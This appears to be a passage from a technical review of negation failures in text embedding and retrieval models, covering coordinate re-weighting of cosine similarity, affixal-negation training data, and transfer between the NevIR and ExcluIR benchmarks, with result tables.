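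Sparacino and colleagues tested their models with instructions that were not in the training data and on several other datasets. On one of these, about treatments for brain tumours, Qwen's figure was lower, at 69.0%. The results are good evidence that the training carries over to new wording. They are weaker evidence about deployed similarity checks, because opposing arguments in ordinary data share few words. A model could do well on these tests and still accept "Administer the study drug" as a rewrite of "Withhold the study drug".

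Cross-encoders, which read the query and document together, did not solve the problem either. When one from the Qwen family, used without further training, reordered the results of the first retrained Qwen model, the share of correct arguments fell from 95% to 64.5%. A cross-encoder has access to the relation between the two texts, but training on ordinary search still teaches it to reward a shared topic.

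### Re-weighting without retraining

Cao's method leaves the embedding model unchanged and rescales the coordinates of its vectors. In outline, each coordinate i gets a weight wᵢ, and the similarity becomes

cos_w(u, v) = Σ wᵢ² uᵢvᵢ / ( √(Σ wᵢ²uᵢ²) · √(Σ wᵢ²vᵢ²) )

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cosine similarity. In the bridge example, suppose the weights are 0.1 for topic, 1 for polarity and 0.1 for wording. The original (10, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0), the negated sentence becomes (1, −1, 0) and the paraphrase becomes (1, 1, 0.3).

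| Sentence | Ordinary cosine with the original | Re-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Negated counterpart | 0.98 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The weights are the same for every sentence, so they cannot add information about any particular one. If re-weighting makes a model better at distinguishing denials from paraphrases, its vectors must already have contained the difference. This directly supports the view that the read-out loses negation. It also fits the finding in *Similarity Is Not Logic* that "not" shifts caption vectors in a consistent direction that ordinary similarity hardly uses.

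If re-weighting works, it also shows that some coordinates of the vector carry more of the negation than others. Re-weighting can only stretch or shrink each coordinate, while a linear probe can also add and subtract them. If topic and polarity were spread evenly over the same coordinates, no choice of weights would bring out one without the other. So a failure would not prove that the information was missing.

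Cao found that re-weighting improved accuracy on negation and lowered agreement with human similarity ratings by only about one point. It also helps when search and duplicate checking need different similarity measures, because a developer can store one vector per text, search with the ordinary cosine and check for duplicates with the weighted one.

Weights fitted to simple negation, however, carried over only weakly to SemAntoNeg, where negation takes a different form. This may be because its correct answers reverse the meaning twice, as when "I'm not innocent" matches "I'm guilty". Weights that magnify the effect of an added "not" may then push the correct answer away along with the wrong one. To do better, the vector would have to represent what "not innocent" means, and rescaling cannot add that if the model has not computed it.

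Search engines can also adjust scores without retraining. *E-SENS* (2026) describes a method for queries with exclusions that lowers the rank of documents similar to the excluded content. But if someone searches for Dutch flowers other than tulips, a useful page about Dutch flowers will probably mention tulips too. A stronger penalty therefore removes more unwanted pages but also loses more relevant ones.

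### Affixal negation as training data

Most training data for negation relies on "not" and a few other common words. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, asked whether a model would learn more from words such as "unable" and "careless". They trained models to predict from one Wikipedia sentence whether the next contained a negation, not to judge similarity. The idea is that context often gives a clue. For example, a sentence such as "She could not open it" is more likely after "The gate was locked."

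The dataset has over 1.8 million examples and 214 negative words and phrases, divided equally among affixal negations, single words, and phrases such as "no longer". Tan and Blanco trained a separate copy of each model on each type, then tested them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Further training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3.2-3B |
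|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary next-sentence prediction, affirmative text | 46.0 | 63.9 | 51.8 |
| Single-word negation | 48.3 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Multi-word negation | 48.9 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Affixal negation | 50.1 | 68.0 | 59.6 |

Training on affixal negation worked best in all three models, and its advantage extended to other forms of negation. On questions whose passages used single-word negation, it raised RoBERTa's score from 57.2% to 70.7%, while training on single-word negation raised the score to 67.5%.

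However, about 10 points of RoBERTa's 14-point gain came from ordinary next-sentence prediction, which was included as a control, so most of the gain was not due to negation. Tan and Blanco describe this control as harmful, which is true for BERT and Llama but not for RoBERTa on this test. The Llama model gained less than a point from any kind of negation, too little to be statistically significant.

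Word variety may explain part of affixal negation's advantage. The affixal examples use 167 different words, the most common of which accounts for about 10% of the examples, whereas "not" accounts for 42% of the single-word examples. To separate the effect of variety from that of negation type, the researchers repeated the training with six words or phrases of each type and equal numbers of examples for each. Affixal negation still gave the best results on CondaQA in all four models, but its lead over the next-best type was only 0.1 to 1.9 points.

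The test closest to a similarity check was a version of NevIR in which a model chooses one document for each query and guessing scores 50%. RoBERTa improved from 73.8% to 77.4%, but only after further training on NevIR data, so this result does not show transfer to new authors. On ScoNe-NLI, which tests the scope of negation, affixal training lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.7%. Predicting whether a writer will use a negation may teach a model when people deny things without teaching it which part of a sentence they deny.

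### Why gains on one test may not carry over

The original *NevIR* study found that adding negation to a search model's training improved its score considerably. *Reproducing NevIR* trained models on either NevIR or ExcluIR and tested them on the other. Training on one dataset did not reliably improve results on the other, and only a cross-encoder generalised between them.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) separates negation expressed by an added element from negation that is part of a word's own meaning. Added elements include "not", prefixes such as "un-", exceptions such as "besides", and quantifiers, as in "some are not". The second kind includes words such as "refuse" and "deny", and antonym pairs such as "fast" and "slow".

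The researchers used a language model to translate each dataset's items into logical notation, then sorted them by type of negation. This method was about 87% accurate on data with known types. Of 225 NevIR pairs, 79 used words such as "not", 54 used affixes and 44 used words like "refuse". Few of the rest used exceptions or quantifiers. In ExcluIR, about 82% of the items were exclusions. Training on one dataset therefore gives a model few examples of the kinds of negation in the other.

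Petcu and colleagues also generated a dataset that covers all the types and trained several models on it. They tested negation on NevIR, using the strict score on which guessing gets 0.25, and ordinary search on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO score is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if none is in the top ten. The table shows results after one pass and after 20 passes through about 2,000 training triples.

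| Model | Training data | NevIR, 1 pass | NevIR, 20 passes | MS MARCO, 1 pass | MS MARCO, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiQA (separate vectors) | NevIR | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| MultiQA (separate vectors) | All types | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B (language model) | NevIR | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B (language model) | All types | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

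Long training on either dataset nearly destroyed the embedding model's performance on ordinary search. But after a single pass over the broader data, the model scored 0.34 on NevIR and still scored 0.33 on MS MARCO. Much of the damage therefore comes from training too long on a narrow task. *Reproducing NevIR* similarly suggests using both negation and ordinary ranking performance to decide when to stop training. Mistral lost little or nothing on MS MARCO, which again suggests that larger models can learn negation with less damage to ordinary search.

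Both models finished with higher scores on NevIR after training on NevIR itself than after training on the broader data. That comparison favours training on NevIR, because its training and test items come from the same source. The generated data were also imperfect. Annotators judged the documents relevant to their queries in only 71% to 77% of cases, and people ranked both documents correctly for about 66% of the items.

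Uneven coverage is a plausible reason for the poor transfer, but the experiments do not isolate it, because NevIR and ExcluIR also differ in where the negation occurs. It is in the documents for NevIR and in the query for ExcluIR. Tan and Blanco's results show that training on one form of negation can help with another, so a model may still handle a type missing from its training data. Petcu and colleagues did not test their retrained models on ExcluIR, which would have shown whether the broader training data closed the gap on exclusions.
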